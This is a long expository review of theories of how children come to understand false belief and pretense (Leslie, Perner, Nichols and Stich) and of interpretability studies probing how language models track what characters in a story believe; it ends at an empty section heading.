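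Wimmer and Perner's 1983 study, in which no child under four passed both stories, also tested whether the children who did pass could reason further from Maxi's belief. If Maxi wants to keep a rival away from the chocolate, he will send the rival to the drawer, where the chocolate actually is, because he thinks it is in the cupboard. According to the abstract on PsychTable, children who had correctly predicted where Maxi would search also worked out where he would send a rival and a friend 85% of the time, whatever their age. In a more natural story, four- to five-year-olds correctly judged that a character was lying only 28% of the time, compared with 94% for five- to six-year-olds.

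In their 1987 study with the Smarties tube, Perner, Leekam and Wimmer tested three other explanations for why younger children fail. The children might forget the important facts, fail to see why anyone would expect candy in the tube, or misunderstand the question. The researchers checked the children's memory, made the expectation more explicit and tried to prevent misunderstandings, but younger three-year-olds still had difficulty.

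Counihan (2002), in *What do four-year-olds have in common with Frege?*, reports a pilot study with eleven Dutch preschoolers, nearly all of them three-year-olds. While the teacher was out of the room, each child hid in a play tent with an experimenter. All but one said that the teacher had not seen them hide. Asked where the teacher thought they were, almost all answered "here" or "in the tent". The sample is tiny, and the children may have thought their teacher knew everything. The teacher mentioned that they seemed surprised when she asked where they had been. Still, they knew she had not seen them hide, and they did not infer from this, as an adult would, that she had a false belief about where they were.

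Perner's account also predicts that young children will recall an earlier pretense more easily than an earlier false belief. Recalling the pretense takes only a second model, but to recall the false belief, a child has to represent herself as having been wrong. Alison Gopnik and Virginia Slaughter tested three- and four-year-olds on both in 1991. The three-year-olds had little trouble saying what they had pretended before they switched to a new pretense, but found it much harder to say what they had believed before they learned the truth. This fits the prediction, though the belief task may also have been harder because children had to set aside a fact rather than another pretense.

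How well three-year-olds remember their false beliefs depends on the procedure. Leslie reported that most children in the 1987 study could say that they had expected candy. Barreau and Morton (1999), in *Pulling smarties out of a bag*, state that 70% of three-year-olds say they had expected pencils, seconds after saying "Smarties". They also describe experiments by Norman Freeman and Hazel Lacohée in which children posted a picture of what they thought was in the tube before they saw inside. With a picture of Smarties as a reminder, 86% recalled their belief correctly. When the children posted real Smarties, correct recall rose only from 30% to 44%, even though some were eating the candy while claiming to have expected pencils.

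Barreau and Morton think the child overwrites her first description of the tube with the new one, so they gave her a chance to store the first description separately. The experimenter emptied the closed tube's contents into a bag without letting the child see them, put the tube away and asked what was in the bag. The child said "Smarties", and the bag turned out to hold marbles. Children were better at recalling what they had thought was in the tube than what they had thought was in the bag.

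The result shows that memory can cause a failure to recall a false belief, but it doesn't show that the successful children understood misrepresentation. Barreau and Morton predicted success even if the stored description wasn't marked as a belief, so a child could pass by retrieving an old description of the tube.

Results from a simplified false-belief task pose a greater difficulty for Perner. The task was designed to help three-year-olds keep track of the character's perspective. Paula Rubio-Fernández and Bart Geurts found that 80% of three-year-olds passed it, compared with 22.7% who passed the candy-tube task, as Medical Xpress reported in *How to pass the false-belief task before your fourth birthday* (2012). If these children understood the character's belief, many three-year-olds have the concept that Perner says they lack. To defend his account, he would have to argue that they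 found the right answer in a simpler way.

### Photographs and signposts

If children discover at four that beliefs are representations, we might expect them to learn about representations from pictures, which they can see and discuss with their parents. Leslie regards this as the most natural form of Perner's theory. In this version, a child would think of Sally as having a mental picture of the marble in the basket, and would predict her behavior by working out what the picture shows. A question about an out-of-date picture should then be no harder than one about an out-of-date belief, since understanding the picture would be part of understanding the belief.

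Leslie and Laila Thaiss found in 1992 that the photograph question is slightly harder than the false-belief question for non-autistic children, but easier for autistic children. Leslie concludes that understanding outdated pictures is neither necessary nor sufficient for passing a false-belief task.

Perner and Leekam reply that a photograph can be outdated without being false. A photograph of a cat on a chair, taken at noon, is a photograph of the chair at noon, so it is still correct after the cat moves to the bed at one o'clock. Maxi's belief is about where the chocolate is *now*, so it becomes false when his mother moves the chocolate.

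A signpost is more like a belief. Suppose an arrow in a village shows where the ice-cream van is. The van drives from the park to the church, but nobody turns the arrow. The arrow is meant to show where the van is now, so it misrepresents the van's location. To predict from the arrow where a stranger will go, a child has to understand that it points to one place while the van is in another.

If Perner is right, children should find false signs about as hard as false beliefs. *A Mental Files Theory of Mind* (2023) lists false signs among the tasks that children master at around four, together with false belief. In *Nonspecificity and theory of mind* (2014), Iao and Leekam found that autistic children also have difficulty with false signs. This weakens the inference that, because autistic children do well with false photographs, their problem concerns minds alone. However, a signpost is a message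 from the person who put it up, and children may understand it partly by thinking about what that person wanted others to believe.

Perner revised the theory in 1995. According to Leslie, he replaced the general understanding of representation with one specific to beliefs, in which the child grasps that Sally "semantically evaluates" a mental representation, roughly meaning that she takes it to be true or false. Leslie objects that the only evidence for this understanding is success on the tasks it is supposed to explain. He also finds it implausible that a child would acquire the concept of belief through a more obscure one. The evidence from signs matters because it would support Perner's account independently of any task about beliefs.

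### Reasoning from what people can see

Even children who pass the standard task may not understand beliefs. *Seeing and Believing* (Hedger, 2018) defends a theory from William Fabricius's laboratory that four- and five-year-olds use *perceptual access reasoning*. Children who reason this way assume that a person who cannot see something does not know about it, and that a person who does not know will get it wrong. They reason that Maxi did not see the chocolate move, so he will go to the wrong place. The only wrong place in the story is the cupboard, so they give the correct answer without thinking about what Maxi believes.

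The theory makes two unusual predictions. First, the same children should do worse if the story includes a third location, because they have two wrong places to choose from. Second, they should fail when Maxi's belief is *true*. If he leaves and returns to a shut cupboard with the chocolate still inside, a child who reasons from perceptual access will think he does not know where it is and predict that he will look in the drawer. Hedger cites evidence for both predictions. Three-year-olds pass the true-belief task because they just report where the chocolate is. Four- and five-year-olds fail it, and six-year-olds pass.

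Wimmer and Perner's question about misleading a rival does not rule out this theory. A child who expects Maxi to get things wrong will expect him to fail to mislead the rival and send him to the drawer, which is also the correct answer. A test with only two locations cannot distinguish the two kinds of reasoning.

Other researchers dispute both of Hedger's lines of evidence. Perner and Horn found that four- and five-year-olds could pass a modified three-location test, though Hedger gives several reasons to doubt this result. Nese Oktay-Gür and Hannes Rakoczy argued in 2017 that the true-belief question confuses older preschoolers because its answer is so obvious that they suspect a trick. If Hedger is right, Perner's definition could still be correct, but children would reach metarepresentation at about six instead of four.

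### Mental files

Perner's later work describes in more detail how a child might keep track of Maxi's belief. He adapted the idea of a *mental file* from philosophers such as François Recanati. A file is a mental record about one object, under a label such as "chocolate". The child has a *regular file* for what she herself knows about the chocolate and opens a *vicarious file* for what Maxi knows about it. In Doherty and Perner's version, she solves the task as follows:

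1. Maxi puts the chocolate in the cupboard, and the child notes this location in both files.
2. His mother moves the chocolate while he is away. The child changes the location in her own file but not in Maxi's, because he did not see the move.
3. When the experimenter asks where Maxi will look, the child reasons from Maxi's file as if it were her own, and answers "in the cupboard". If she wanted to fetch the chocolate for him, she would use her own file and go to the drawer.

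The child has to link the files, or she would be thinking of two different pieces of chocolate. But information must not flow freely along the link. Perner, Huemer and Leahy (2015), in *Mental files and belief*, write that misinformation in a vicarious file "must be quarantined" to keep it from contaminating the regular one. They distinguish this restricted link from an ordinary link, which connects two of a person's own files about one object and lets information pass both ways.

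On this account, children become able to link files at age four. Infants may already have vicarious files, but these are unlinked. An infant who happens to follow an object with someone else's file may look toward the place where that person will search, but she cannot deliberately consult the file while thinking about the object from her own point of view. Doherty and Perner think this could explain why infant studies of false belief give such unstable results, with only about half of replications succeeding.

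Linking should also help with tasks that do not involve beliefs. In one game, a character calls an animal a rabbit, and the child has to give a different name for it, such as "bunny". Three-year-olds usually repeat "rabbit", although they know both words. Across eleven experiments with 513 children in total, success at this game correlated with success on false-belief tasks. The correlations ranged from 0.53 to 0.77, and from 0.29 to 0.59 after controlling for age or for age and verbal intelligence. Poor self-control is unlikely to explain the errors, because children had no comparable trouble naming the other color of a two-colored object. They could also invent a pretend identity for an object, as one would expect if pretense does not require them to reconcile two serious descriptions of it.

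The theory also makes a more surprising prediction. Suppose a child knows that a rubber die is also an eraser, and a puppet called Heinz sees the die but cannot tell that it erases. Many four- to six-year-olds correctly say that Heinz does not know the die is an eraser. But when asked where he will look for an eraser, they choose the die about as often as an ordinary eraser in another box. On Perner's account, they wrongly give Heinz an "eraser" file for the die because the object in front of him is in fact an eraser.

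If so, the error should disappear when Heinz only hears about "the die", or when he sees it before the child learns that it erases. Huemer, Perner and Leahy (2017), in *Mental files theory of mind*, tested 129 children between about three and seven. The most important group was the 70 children who could pass a false-belief task but not a harder one about what someone thinks he knows. At least 73% of their answers were correct in the new conditions, and only the original condition was still difficult. The rival explanations considered in the paper predicted no such difference.

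The same paper revised the account of how a child forms a vicarious file. Perner had earlier suggested that children copy their own files, much as Leslie's decoupler copies a primary representation. But a child can have a vicarious file for Heinz under a label for which she has no file of her own, so Huemer and colleagues suppose that she opens a new file when Heinz sees or hears about the object.

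Success in these experiments is good evidence that children track whose information is whose, but a child could do this without thinking of either file as a representation. Doherty and Perner see it as an advantage that they don't have to decide whether the child has a full concept of belief. The file account thus explains more of the children's answers than Perner's original theory did, partly because it requires less of the child than metarepresentation in his strict sense.

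The fact that a file belongs to Maxi also doesn't imply that he *believes* what is in it. Perner (1994) had raised a similar problem for the theory that we understand others by simulating them. *The Necessity and Impossibility of Simulation* considers someone who imagines being Smith and says "Dewey won the election". The sentence doesn't show whether the speaker is simulating Smith's belief or Smith's pretense, so the speaker has to decide that beforehand. Likewise, a child needs more than the contents of a vicarious file to know which attitude they belong to.

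Perner also gives evidence that attitudes can be harder for children to understand than contents. In a story much like Maxi's, 70% of thirty children aged between four years eight months and five years five months knew where John would say his chocolates were, but only 33% knew that he would claim to *know* where they were.

### Two variables for one box

In *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought*, Chandra, Ragan-Kelley and colleagues (2026) write the candy-box task as a short program in memo, a programming language for modeling how people reason about other people's minds. Memo has special statements such as *knows*, *wants* and *thinks*, and Chandra and colleagues propose that having a theory of mind is like having such a language.

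In the program for an adult, the observer's own belief about the box is the variable *contents*, with the value "pencil". A *thinks* statement then sets up the friend's view of the box, which has its own variable, *contents′*, with the value "candy". The friend guesses whatever is most likely to match *contents′*, so the program predicts that the friend will say "candy". The value of *contents* stays "pencil".

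To model three-year-olds, Chandra and colleagues remove the *thinks* and *observes* statements and call the remaining language memo-junior. It still has *knows*, which gives a person direct access to a value in the observer's description of the world. Without *thinks*, a programmer cannot create *contents′*. In the closest available program, the friend knows *contents*, and the program predicts, as three-year-olds do, that the friend will say "pencil".

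Memo-junior can also describe some things that young children do well. In a well-known experiment, toddlers who preferred crackers gave broccoli to an adult who had shown that she liked it. Memo-junior can describe this because *wants* does not require a second description of the present situation. *Knows* is also simpler than *thinks*, and programmers use it more often. It appears 87 times in the 24 models in memo's documentation, while *thinks* appears 43 times.

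The model makes the idea of a conceptual change at four precise, since every memo-junior program is also a memo program but not the other way round. It is not evidence that this change happens, because Chandra and colleagues explicitly stipulate that three-year-olds cannot represent false beliefs. Someone who agrees with Leslie could give the child the full language and suppose that she fills *contents′* with her own value by default, and this program would also output "pencil".

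The adult program also fits Leslie's sense of metarepresentation better than Perner's. It ties a separate content to an agent and an attitude, but it contains no statement that the friend's thought is a representation, or that it is wrong. Predicting the friend's guess requires only keeping the two values apart and using the friend's. Pretense also requires two values, since a two-year-old can describe the object in her hand as a banana and, in the game, as a telephone. If three-year-olds cannot create a second variable for a friend's belief, they must have some other way to create one for a game.

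## Nichols and Stich's Belief Box and Possible World Box

A two-year-old who pretends that a banana is a telephone needs to keep what she is pretending separate from what she believes. In *A Cognitive Theory of Pretense*, Nichols and Stich propose that the human mind has a separate workspace for this, the Possible World Box. While the child plays, her own beliefs stay in the Belief Box, and the Possible World Box contains a description of what the world would be like if the banana were a telephone. On this view, she can pretend without Leslie's concept PRETEND and without understanding what a representation is.

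### What a box is

The boxes come from cognitive scientists' diagrams of the mind. Scientists who put beliefs in one box and desires in another are claiming that the two have different causes and effects. Perception causes some beliefs, and people infer others from what they already believe. Some desires, such as wanting a drink, come from systems that monitor the body, while others come from working out how to get something one already wants. People use beliefs and desires in a practical reasoning system to decide what to do. Nichols and Stich stress that the beliefs in the Belief Box need not be in the same part of the brain and may differ from one another in important ways.

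Someone who believes that Socrates was an Athenian has a representation with that content which plays the role of a belief. Someone who wants sunshine tomorrow has a representation of a sunny day which plays the role of a desire. Representations in the Possible World Box have a third role, which is to describe what the world would be like under some assumption that the person may neither believe nor want to be true. The assumption can even be impossible, since someone can suppose that there is a greatest prime number.

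If Bill believes that the earth is flat and Sue pretends that it is, their representations have the same content but different roles. Nichols and Stich use this case against one reading of Perner, who suggested that a child marks her pretend model as "nonreal" or "hypothetical". The case is a counterexample if Perner means that pretense and belief are about different situations, but Nichols and Stich think his view is close to their own if he means that the mind uses the two models differently.

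### How the workspace fills up

When a child starts to pretend that a banana is a telephone, the premise *this is a telephone* enters her Possible World Box. Very little follows from this premise alone. She also needs her knowledge of what people do with telephones, which is in her Belief Box. Nichols and Stich therefore suppose that her beliefs become available in the Possible World Box too.

But she also believes that she is holding a banana and that nobody can make calls with it. If she reasoned from the premise and all her beliefs together, she would keep contradicting herself. Nichols and Stich point out that people deal with a similar problem whenever they learn something unexpected. Nichols believes that his baby is asleep with her teddy bear beside her. Then he hears the bear hit the floor, followed by giggling. He stops believing that she is asleep, but keeps nearly all his other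 beliefs.

They call the mechanism that makes such changes the *UpDater*. In pretense, it treats the premise like a newly learned fact and removes or changes whatever conflicts with the premise in the Possible World Box. The child's actual beliefs don't change. Nobody knows how the mind decides which beliefs a new fact affects, a difficulty that cognitive scientists call the frame problem. Nichols and Stich reply that every theory needs something like the UpDater to explain ordinary learning, so they have not invented it to explain pretense.

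The mind's ordinary *inference mechanism* then works out what follows. Nichols and Stich asked ten college students to act out scenes such as a visit to a fast-food restaurant. A student playing the cashier charged $4.85, took $20 in play money and handed back $15.15, using the same arithmetic as in a real shop. The researchers wanted realistic examples of adult pretense and did not design the sessions as an experiment.

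Inference leaves many details of a pretence open. For example, the premise that one is dining in a restaurant does not imply that one will order chicken pasta. Nichols and Stich assign such choices to a *Script Elaborator*. A script is stored knowledge of how a situation usually goes, such as ordering, then paying, then eating. Scripts guide pretence, but pretenders can depart from them. In one case, a student playing a waiter brought a diner a two-handed Japanese sword to cut his lamb chops, and later decapitated the diner's imaginary companion with it. Nichols and Stich admit that they have no detailed account of how the Script Elaborator works.

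The same inference mechanism can work on the contents of both boxes because they are in the same *code*. A pretend thought has the same form as a belief and gets its meaning in the same way. As in Leslie's theory, the child can therefore use in the game what she already knows about telephones. Emotional systems may also respond to the contents of either box, which would help explain why imagining a danger can be frightening.

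The students said no when asked whether they were pretending that one could peel or eat a telephone. Nichols and Stich infer that people represent the prop with the premise *this is a telephone*, where "this" refers to the banana without bringing its properties into the pretense. Leslie and Frith moved the banana outside the quotation marks for a similar reason.

### The tea party

The same components can explain what happens in Leslie's experiment, in which a child pretends to fill two empty cups:

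1. The experimenter suggests a tea party, and the premise *we are having a tea party* enters the child's Possible World Box.
2. Her beliefs become available there, including the belief that liquid runs out of an upturned cup.
3. She "fills" both cups. *Both cups are full* enters the Possible World Box, and the UpDater removes *both cups are empty* from it. Her Belief Box still represents both cups as empty.
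4. The experimenter turns the green cup upside down. The child sees this, and it becomes part of the description in the Possible World Box.
5. The inference mechanism combines this event with what she knows about liquids and adds *the green cup is empty*. The UpDater removes the claim that the green cup is full.
6. The Script Elaborator could now add something that does not follow from any of this, such as the arrival of a toy donkey as another guest.
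7. When the experimenter asks which cup is empty, the child points to the green one.

All of Leslie's two-year-olds chose the correct cups. On Nichols and Stich's account, *the green cup is empty* was by then in both the Belief Box, where it functioned as a belief, and the Possible World Box, where it was part of the pretense. The other cup was represented as empty in the Belief Box and full in the Possible World Box.

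The result is weak evidence for a separate workspace, because Leslie can explain the same answers by putting quotation marks around the pretend contents. Nichols and Stich regard these marks as another notation for a box, since pretend contents have different effects from beliefs in both theories.

### Why pretenders do anything

Imagining a tea party does not by itself make anyone lift a cup. One possible explanation of pretend behavior is that the pretend premise is added to the Belief Box and influences behavior as a belief does. Nichols and Stich tentatively attribute this view to Robert Gordon and John Barker, and raise several objections. Someone who pretended that there was a burglar in the basement would really believe it, and might still believe it after the game. The view also fails to explain why children who are not hungry pretend to eat mud pies, or how people pretend to be dead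 cats, which have no desires for the pretender to adopt.

Nichols and Stich instead connect the Possible World Box to action through *conditional beliefs*. As the description of the pretend world develops, the pretender comes to believe that if the premise were true, certain other things would or might be true. She also has a real desire to behave somewhat like a person or object in that world. A student pretending to be a train believes that a train would move along and make a chugging noise. He wants to behave roughly like one, so he walks around jerkily and says "chugga chugga".

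Because the pretender wants only to behave in a similar way, her other desires can limit what she does. One student who was pretending to have heard a burglar touched the 9-1-1 buttons on a real telephone without pressing them, because she did not want the police to come. Nichols and Stich do not explain why people want to pretend. They compare this question to why people want to have sex, and suspect that both need an evolutionary answer.

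Nichols and Stich think Leslie's theory doesn't explain why a child pretends. On his account, she guides her play with the representation *I PRETEND this banana "it is a telephone"*. If this representation is a belief, they argue, it doesn't give her a reason to do anything. If it is a desire, she has a motive but still needs to know how to pretend that something is a telephone. The natural answer is that she should behave roughly as she would if the banana were a telephone. But then her desire to pretend is nearly the same desire that Nichols and Stich already attribute to her, and it is no longer evidence that she understands pretending as a mental state.

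They also reject Leslie's argument from the match between pretense and belief reports. They argue that the two match because pretending is a propositional attitude like any other. A child can want to meet Santa Claus although he does not exist, just as she can pretend there is a spoon when there is none. If the match showed that pretenders need the concept PRETEND, it would also show that nobody could want anything without the concept of wanting.

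The evidence from autism does not settle the dispute either. Nichols and Stich accept that pretending and understanding false beliefs may share a mechanism, which in their theory would put representations into the Possible World Box. Damage to this mechanism could impair both abilities whether or not pretending requires the concept PRETEND.

### Attributing beliefs to other people

In their book *Mindreading*, Nichols and Stich (2003) argue that people also use this machinery to understand other minds. According to a review of the book by the philosopher Peter Carruthers, separate mechanisms detect what another person perceives, what she wants, and any beliefs of hers that differ from one's own. The Possible World Box contains a description of the world as she sees it. One's own inference and planning mechanisms then work out what else she might believe or do, while a "Mind-reading coordinator"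 manages the process.

A person's description of someone else's world includes her own beliefs by default. A child who thinks about Maxi does not have to work out that he believes chocolate is edible or that cupboards have doors. She believes these things herself and assumes he does too. She needs to change the description only where she has reason to think he disagrees.

To predict where Maxi will look for his chocolate, she has to notice that he did not see his mother move it. She then replaces *the chocolate is in the drawer* with *the chocolate is in the cupboard* in her description of his world. Her planning mechanism works out that someone in that world who wanted the chocolate would go to the cupboard. Her conclusion that Maxi will look there is one of her own beliefs. If she does not notice that he missed the move, the default remains in place and she says "in the drawer".

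The default explains why three-year-olds answer according to their own beliefs, but so does Leslie's selection process, which also starts from what the child believes. We therefore cannot use the typical error in the Maxi task to decide between the two theories.

Nichols and Stich (1998), in *Rethinking Co-cognition*, had already discussed how far understanding others depends on sharing their beliefs. They cite the philosopher Donald Davidson's later view that interpreters must assume other people mostly share their beliefs. But their example of Jack, an atheist, shows that people can also reason about beliefs they do not share. Jack hears a list of statements that Pam accepts about an invented New Age religion. The statements make no sense to him, but with enough of them he can infer from their logical form that Pam believes her friend Sam will lose his "Clear". Jack's own religious beliefs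 do not help him, and he could not adopt Pam's even for the sake of argument, because he does not understand them.

Nichols and Stich also suggest a way to test whether pretending and attributing beliefs depend on the same workspace. Researchers could ask Mary to pretend that trees are conscious, and then ask her to describe the beliefs of someone who really believes this. If both tasks use the same workspace, what she pretends and what she describes should be similar. But a close match would not prove that they do, because Mary would draw on the same background knowledge both times.

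### Knowing what one believes

A person who believes that the chocolate is in the drawer can usually say so. According to Nichols and Stich, in *Reading One's Own Mind*, she can also form the belief that she believes it, using a *Monitoring Mechanism* that works in three steps:

1. It copies the representation *the chocolate is in the drawer* from her Belief Box.
2. It inserts the copy into the frame *I believe that ...*.
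3. It places the result, *I believe that the chocolate is in the drawer*, back in the Belief Box.

She therefore has two beliefs, one about the chocolate and one about herself. She can have the first without the second, and the first alone is enough to send her to the drawer. Similarly, wanting water can make someone reach for a glass even if they never think of themselves as wanting it.

Stich and Tarzia (2015), in *The pretense debate*, illustrate the point with a New Caledonian crow that bends a piece of wire to get food out of a narrow pipe. The crow's behavior is good evidence that it wants the food and has beliefs about how to get it, but it is not evidence that the crow has the concept of belief or thinks of itself as having beliefs. On this account, having a belief depends on the role a representation plays, and a creature can have beliefs without representing any of them *as* beliefs.

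The Monitoring Mechanism account is a rival to the view that people know their own minds through the theory they use to understand others. Nichols and Stich think it absurd to suppose that people infer their thoughts from their own behavior. They cite an experiment in which people judged whether two letters, such as R and P, were in alphabetical order. Participants reported running through part of the alphabet in their heads, which they could hardly have learned by observing their own behavior. Their reaction times correlated with the number of letters they said they had recalled.

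But people are sometimes wrong about their own minds. In another study, people who thought a pill would give them heart palpitations and other symptoms tolerated stronger electric shocks. The pill was a placebo, and most of them denied that what they had heard about it had affected them. Nichols and Stich explain such mistakes by distinguishing detecting a mental state from reasoning about its effects. A person can use the Monitoring Mechanism to detect what she believes, but she needs a theory of mind to work out how that belief affected her behavior.

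The theory of mind can also produce a thought of the form *I believe that p*, and this thought may conflict with what the Monitoring Mechanism produces. Nichols and Stich leave open which of the two determines what the person says, so someone could sincerely report a belief that does not play the role of a belief in her mind.

The mechanism is supposed to work early in childhood, before children understand much about beliefs. Nichols and Stich therefore accept that a young child's *I believe that p* might not yet mean what it means for an adult. They suggest writing it as *I bel that p* until the child can draw the right inferences from it. The mechanism does not guarantee that children will remember their earlier false beliefs. Once a child has seen candles in a crayon box, her Belief Box no longer contains the belief that there are crayons inside, so copying her current beliefs cannot recover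 what she thought before.

Nichols and Stich say that such a mechanism would be "trivial to implement". Carruthers disagrees, because the mechanism would have to search a person's millions of stored beliefs for the relevant one. If it monitored only currently active beliefs, it would need connections to the many systems that use them. He also notes that someone can say "today is Monday" without first forming a belief about her own belief. He thinks people learn about their own attitudes partly from inner speech and mental images, using the same faculty they apply to others.

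This objection weakens the case for the Monitoring Mechanism, since inner speech could explain why people can report their thoughts while they solve a problem. It does not affect the point about the crow, because Carruthers also accepts that a person can believe that today is Monday before she has any thoughts about believing it.

### Could beliefs and desires be enough?

Langland-Hassan, in *Pretense, Imagination, and Belief*, argues that pretense does not need a Possible World Box at all. On this "single attitude" account, a child at the tea party has only ordinary beliefs and desires:

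- She believes that the experimenter has started a game of acting as would be appropriate at a tea party, and she wants to play.
- She sees the experimenter act as if he were pouring tea, and believes that both cups would be full if he had really poured it.
- She concludes that she should act as if both cups were full.
- When he upturns the green cup, she infers that it would now be empty if both had been full.
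- She concludes that she should act as if the green cup were empty and the other full, and she points accordingly.

All of these beliefs can be true, and none conflicts with her belief that both cups are really empty. She never has the separate thought *this cup is full*, so Langland-Hassan sees nothing to quarantine. Similarly, someone can insinuate that the governor is a crook without having an "insinuation box" that contains the thought *the governor is a crook*.

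Langland-Hassan also argues that putting a premise into a separate box is "either needless or useless". Suppose someone wants to know what would happen if the Chicago Cubs won the World Series. If she already believes that winning teams hold parades, she can apply this belief to the Cubs without first representing them as having won. If she has no relevant beliefs, putting *the Cubs have won* into the Possible World Box will not help, because everything else in the box comes from her beliefs.

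However, a workspace might help her combine beliefs she already has. Someone may know all the rules of chess without knowing where a particular series of moves leads, and the easiest way to find out may be to suppose that each move has happened. Langland-Hassan would reply that she can do this with a series of beliefs about what would follow from what. Both explanations fit success at the tea party equally well.

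The single attitude account also needs a form of quarantine. The child has to remember that *we are acting as if both cups are full* without concluding that they are. Nichols and Stich keep the pretend content out of her beliefs by giving it a different role, while Langland-Hassan embeds it in larger beliefs that do not imply it. Langland-Hassan's method requires fewer parts, and we already need it to explain how someone can believe that Maxi thinks the chocolate is in the cupboard without believing that it is there.

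Emotions may provide better evidence for a separate attitude. Nichols and Stich describe a four-year-old boy, Abe, who refused to pretend that a monster was coming because it was "too scary". It is not obvious why believing that a monster would be frightening should frighten him when he knows that none is coming. Langland-Hassan sets aside emotional responses and the evidence from autism, so his argument shows at most that pretend behavior alone does not require a Possible World Box.

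### Imagination and perception

In *Imagination Is Where the Action Is*, the philosopher Neil Van Leeuwen (2011) accepts that people have imaginative attitudes distinct from belief, but denies that imagination influences pretense only through conditional beliefs. In one example, two comedians acting out a duel pretended to mount pterodactyls and joust, though neither believed he would mount a pterodactyl if he were in a duel.

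Nichols and Stich could answer that the Script Elaborator first added pterodactyls to the scene. Each comedian would then need to believe only that duelists on pterodactyls might joust. Van Leeuwen also objects that someone pretending to be a doctor can choose whether to perform or refuse an operation, but people cannot choose their beliefs. The same answer works here, because on the revised account the pretender chooses what to add to the pretense and then forms beliefs about what would follow. However, the theory then relies even more on the Script Elaborator, its least developed part.

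Van Leeuwen also considers an adult who pretends to be a child pretending to be a dinosaur. He thinks Nichols and Stich would have to say the adult has an incoherent belief about what he would do if he were a child and if he were a dinosaur. But the adult could believe that a child pretending to be a dinosaur would stomp and roar. Van Leeuwen replies that Nichols and Stich cannot appeal to the concept of pretending, because they reject Leslie's use of it. However, they deny only that young children need this concept, and explicitly say that adults have beliefs about pretending.

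In Van Leeuwen's own theory, mental images become part of what a person sees and help guide her movements directly. He once met a skunk while jogging, pictured how far it might spray, and ran across the street along a path that avoided the imagined spray. To know how far to run, he had to place the spray in the same space as the street. He could have planned the same path if he had only been pretending there was a skunk.

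The example shows a limitation of describing the Possible World Box only in sentences. A child who pours imaginary tea has to aim at a real cup, and the sentence *the cup is full* does not specify how she should move her hand. But Van Leeuwen acknowledges that researchers have not rigorously tested whether images combine with perception during pretense. His view still requires quarantine, because he thinks people would be confused if they mixed imagination with reality in their beliefs. A pretender sees the street and the imagined skunk together, but still believes that the skunk is imaginary.

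### What a child must understand about her partner

Nichols and Stich used an "as-if" description to explain how children recognize pretense in others. Friedman and Leslie objected that this description covers much behavior that is not pretense and leaves out some that is, such as pushing a pencil along and saying "vroom". Stich and Tarzia concede that the criticism is persuasive and propose a new account, in which children recognize a "pretense game" without attributing mental states to the other players. The concession does not affect the Possible World Box, since they think both sides agree on how the mind keeps pretend contents separate from beliefs.

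Nichols and Stich's account of why people pretend already comes closer to explaining the pencil example. They say that a pretender wants to behave like some person *or object* in the imagined world. Cars move and make engine noises, so a child who wants to imitate one has a reason to say "vroom". The difficulty is explaining how an onlooker knows that she is imitating a car.

Langland-Hassan suggests that an onlooker recognizes pretense by noticing both signals, such as knowing looks and exaggerated gestures, and some behavior that would be appropriate if the pretense were true. A mother who mistakes a crumb for a fly and swats it gives no such signals, so her child has no reason to think that she is pretending. The gestures need not fit the pretense, because a child can recognize from them that a game is under way and work out what the game is from the rest of the behavior.

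This greatly weakens the objection that the description covers too many cases. Langland-Hassan supposes that children learn the signals through experience and encouragement, as they learn the rules of other games. They would have to learn them quickly, since some children seem to recognize simple pretense well before they are two. Leslie avoids this problem by treating PRETEND as an innate concept, but Stich and Tarzia object that he does not explain how the concept enables a child to recognize pretense or know what to do when she joins in.

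## How language models look up what a character believes

Leslie, Perner, and Nichols and Stich had to infer what happens in a child's mind from what she does and says. Researchers who study a language model can read and change its activations. In early work, they mostly tested whether the activations contain information about a character's belief. Prakash and colleagues have since traced, layer by layer, how a model finds the answer when asked what a character believes.

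### What probes found

Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) used stories from BigToM, a set of theory-of-mind questions for language models. In one story, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker replaces the oat milk with almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version and misses it in the other. The researchers gave Mistral-7B-Instruct a story followed by a statement such as "The milk pitcher contains oat milk". They trained one set of linear probes to classify whether the statement was true from the character's point of view, and another set to classify whether it was true for a reader who knows everything that happened.

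The probes read the model's *attention heads*. Each layer has several heads, which work in parallel and can move different information between positions. The probes could decode the omniscient reader's view from many heads. For Noor's belief, probes on most heads did no better than chance, but those on a group of heads in the middle layers were over 80% accurate. Zhu and colleagues describe the omniscient view as the model's own belief, though it concerns the facts of the story, not what the model takes to be true.

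The researchers also pushed the heads' activations toward the pattern for "true for Noor, false for the reader". Mistral's accuracy rose from 33% to 66% on false-belief questions and fell from 95% to 85% on true-belief questions. Random pushes had almost no effect. In a second model, DeepSeek-7B, accuracy rose from 47% to 74% on false-belief questions and fell from 73% to 63% on true-belief questions. DeepSeek got both versions right for 38% of the stories, up from 37%, so the push seems to have made one type of answer more likely without making the model better at telling the two situations apart.

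In *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) later applied similar probes to two models that process video as well as text, and also found attention heads that distinguish the two perspectives.

Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2024), in *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations*, examined 12 models of different sizes. Probes for the omniscient view reached 95% accuracy even in a model with only 70 million parameters. That task is easy because the coworker swaps the milk in both versions of Noor's story, so a probe can classify the statement correctly just by detecting whether it names the new milk. Probes for the character's belief reached about 80% in Llama-2-13B and 60% in Pythia-12B, a model of similar size.

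These probes were also sensitive to wording. Their accuracy generally fell when the researchers added ten random tokens or an irrelevant statement. It even fell when the researchers specified that the statement referred to the end of the story, which should have made the task clearer, but probes for the omniscient view stayed accurate.

A successful probe shows that information can be read from the model's activations, but not that the model uses it. Steering shows that changing the activations can change the answer, but a large enough change might do this without resembling anything in the model's normal computation. Neither method explains how the model gets from the story to the words "oat milk".

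### Bob's bottle and Carla's cup

To study this process, Prakash and colleagues needed stories in which they could change one element without changing the rest. This is difficult in BigToM. If a story depends on someone opening a gate and releasing a flood, the rest makes no sense if the gate stays shut. They therefore wrote CausalToM, a set of story templates filled from lists of 103 characters, 21 objects and 23 *states*, their term for what an object contains.

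In a typical story, Bob and Carla work in a busy restaurant. Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, and then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. The model is asked what one of them believes a container holds. The prompt states that characters form beliefs only about what they do or observe, and that the model should answer "unknown" if a character has no belief about a container. The correct answer is "beer" for Bob and the bottle, but "unknown" for Bob and the cup, since nothing in the story indicates that he saw Carla fill it.

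Unlike Maxi, nobody in this story has a false belief. Bob is right about the bottle and has no belief about the cup. A model could answer the CausalToM questions by tracking who filled what, without representing anyone as mistaken.

### Pointers and addresses

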